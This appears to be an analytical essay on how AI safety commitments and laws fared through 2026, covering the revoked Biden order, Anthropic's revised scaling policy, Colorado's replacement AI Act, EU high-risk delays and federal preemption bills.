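President Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to demand information from developers. A company had to tell the government about any training run above the 10^26 threshold, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not require a developer to pass a test or withhold a model.

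Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks, and the White House said in July 2024 that they had finished every one due by then. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published guidance on the risks of generative AI. The White House science office wrote rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, and federally funded researchers had to follow them when choosing a supplier. To carry out the order's reporting requirement, the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

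Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and undo whatever obstructed American leadership in AI. The revocation ended the order's reporting requirement for developers of the most powerful models, and the rule to implement that requirement was never completed. OpenAI and Anthropic could still share models with the government under their voluntary agreements.

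Much of the other work survived because agencies had already turned it into separate documents. NIST kept its guidance, though Kraus notes that the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's main risk framework. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the DNA rules. State laws kept the 10^26 threshold. The revocation therefore most weakened the part of the order that bound developers directly.

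### Anthropic's pledge to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures cannot keep up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 the policy's most significant update yet.

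Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations and commitments differ widely for a model that could help expert teams make biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it, which would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as the ones it introduced in 2025 for less dangerous capabilities, applied to more uses, along with research on the most likely threats and advice to policymakers.

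The company added some duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that its current models did not yet require this. It also promised to match the stricter recommendations in some situations where it can be confident its competitors are doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), released in April, kept the same main sections.

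Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It reasoned that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

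The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty helps to explain Holden Karnofsky's complaint about pressure to declare models safe, because unclear results make it easier to reach a convenient conclusion. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing RAND's view that the top level of security is "currently not possible".

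Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the pledge as firm. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the new version as abandoning earlier commitments, and points out that Karnofsky, who advocated the change, did not work at Anthropic when the company made them. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

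The critics have a good point that Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the pledge had forced it to stop. Anthropic concedes that it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and continuing with everyone else. A version of the policy from October 2024 had already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. In Anthropic's favour, it had left the higher safeguards largely undefined and could have defined them so loosely that it never had to pause, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

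Anthropic still paused voluntarily later in 2026, but it chose the length and terms of each pause, and outsiders had no published rule to judge the pauses by.

### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, making his state the first with comprehensive AI regulation, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The Act required companies that made or used high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or lending, to assess the systems' effects and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 legislators delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

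xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that parts of the Act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department then moved to join the case, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports. Under an agreement described in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, the state's attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request to block it. A magistrate judge approved the freeze. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, which passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. Polis signed it on 14 May.

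The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It drops the detailed impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A rejected job applicant should learn that software influenced the decision, but the law no longer requires the employer to check that software for bias. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

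The lawsuit cannot be the only cause of the retreat, because the first delay came eight months before xAI sued. Polis had spent two years urging legislators to revise the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), and had supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. The lawsuit probably made legislators act faster and affected some details. For example, they left out a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

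### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's rules for high-risk systems resemble Colorado's original law. Providers of software for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

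The European Commission argued that companies needed more time because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for showing compliance. The missing standards were a real problem, but the Commission was also under political pressure. Kraus recounts that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rollout in the first half of 2025, and that the Trump administration lobbied against the Act. French opposition had begun by 2023, when Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned that the costs of complying "could kill Mistral".

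The Omnibus left in place the AI Act's existing prohibitions, the duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to impose fines. From 2 December 2026, it also bans using AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators agreed to the ban a few months after the Grok scandal, which probably made it easier to pass.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Because of the delay, some recruitment software sold before December 2027 may never have to comply. Colorado's retreat also began with a delay.

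### Attempts to override state laws

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by December 2026, despite several attempts. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried again through the annual defence bill and failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

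On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for identifying those laws. The threat still influenced Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Connecticut passed a broad AI law anyway, and its governor signed it despite an industry request for a veto.

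The White House also intervened directly in Utah. HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, allowed whistleblowers to sue, and required child protection plans for popular chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter of 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter is a plausible cause, especially in a Republican state, although it does not show how many senators changed their minds. The table omits HB 286 because it never became law, so counting rollbacks understates the effect of federal pressure.

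Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws became narrower during 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models but still let states regulate how people use them. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers opposed the freeze because they expected technology companies to use it in court against other state laws. In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this change won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group.

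The July bill would still have displaced the main state laws on frontier models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law it was aimed at. In exchange, it offered stricter federal duties than California's:

- Large developers would need an annual independent audit and would have to publish a redacted version of the report.
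- The very largest would have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.
- Most penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, not just once as under SB 53.
- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

Under the bill, a developer could challenge a suspension at a hearing where the government would have to justify it. Anthropic had no such hearing when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos. This procedure would become the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still claim that an export control had a different basis.

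On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act into a federal minimum and let states keep more protective laws, an approach known as floor preemption. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to prohibit preemption altogether, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), but he had not endorsed Trahan's changes by the start of that month. A federal minimum would protect the stricter parts of SB 53 and RAISE, but companies that want a single national rulebook would have less reason to support the bill.

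### Why some safeguards survived

Whether a measure was law partly explains whether it lasted. Trump needed one signature to revoke Biden's order, and Anthropic and Google only had to publish new documents. SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models are law and have not changed since they took effect. But legislators did change Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk duties, which were also law, and the two institutes have lasted without a statute of their own. Legislation mainly made withdrawal slower and more public. Colorado took two years to replace its Act, and the EU took eight months to pass the Omnibus after the Commission proposed it.

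Legislators weakened both of those laws before their main duties took effect. At that stage, a law's supporters have no example of someone it has protected to set against the costs companies expect. Two cases are too few to establish that this is a general weakness, but if it is, Illinois's audit requirement will be vulnerable until 2028.

More of the cases in the table fit the explanation that safeguards last when they cost the firm little. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, and it has survived. The White House commitments were vague enough to cost little, so companies had little reason to renounce them. A pause in training could have been ruinous, and Google's pledge excluded it from military contracts. Anthropic's own account supports this explanation. The company kept the 2025 protections, which it had introduced "at reasonable costs", and gave up its unconditional commitment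 to the higher ones. The reasoning may be circular, however, since a safeguard can look expensive in hindsight because a company dropped it.

Whether competitors have the same duty matters most for voluntary promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote policies that take competitors' conduct into account, and Google dropped its pledge after other developers had accepted military work. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. This explanation benefits companies because it shifts blame to their competitors. It also explains changes to laws less well. Colorado's Act would have covered every company making high-risk decisions about the state's residents, and legislators still replaced it. But governments do worry about competitors elsewhere, as Cédric O's warning about Mistral shows.

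None of the three explanations easily accounts for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. The ban was voluntary, it removed part of the company's main product, and competitors had no identical rule, yet it was apparently still in place a year later. Lawsuits and regulators had made it risky to bring the feature back. Cost is therefore the best explanation, provided that it includes what a company could lose by dropping a safeguard. Anthropic's pledge had little such protection, because breaking it carried no legal penalty.
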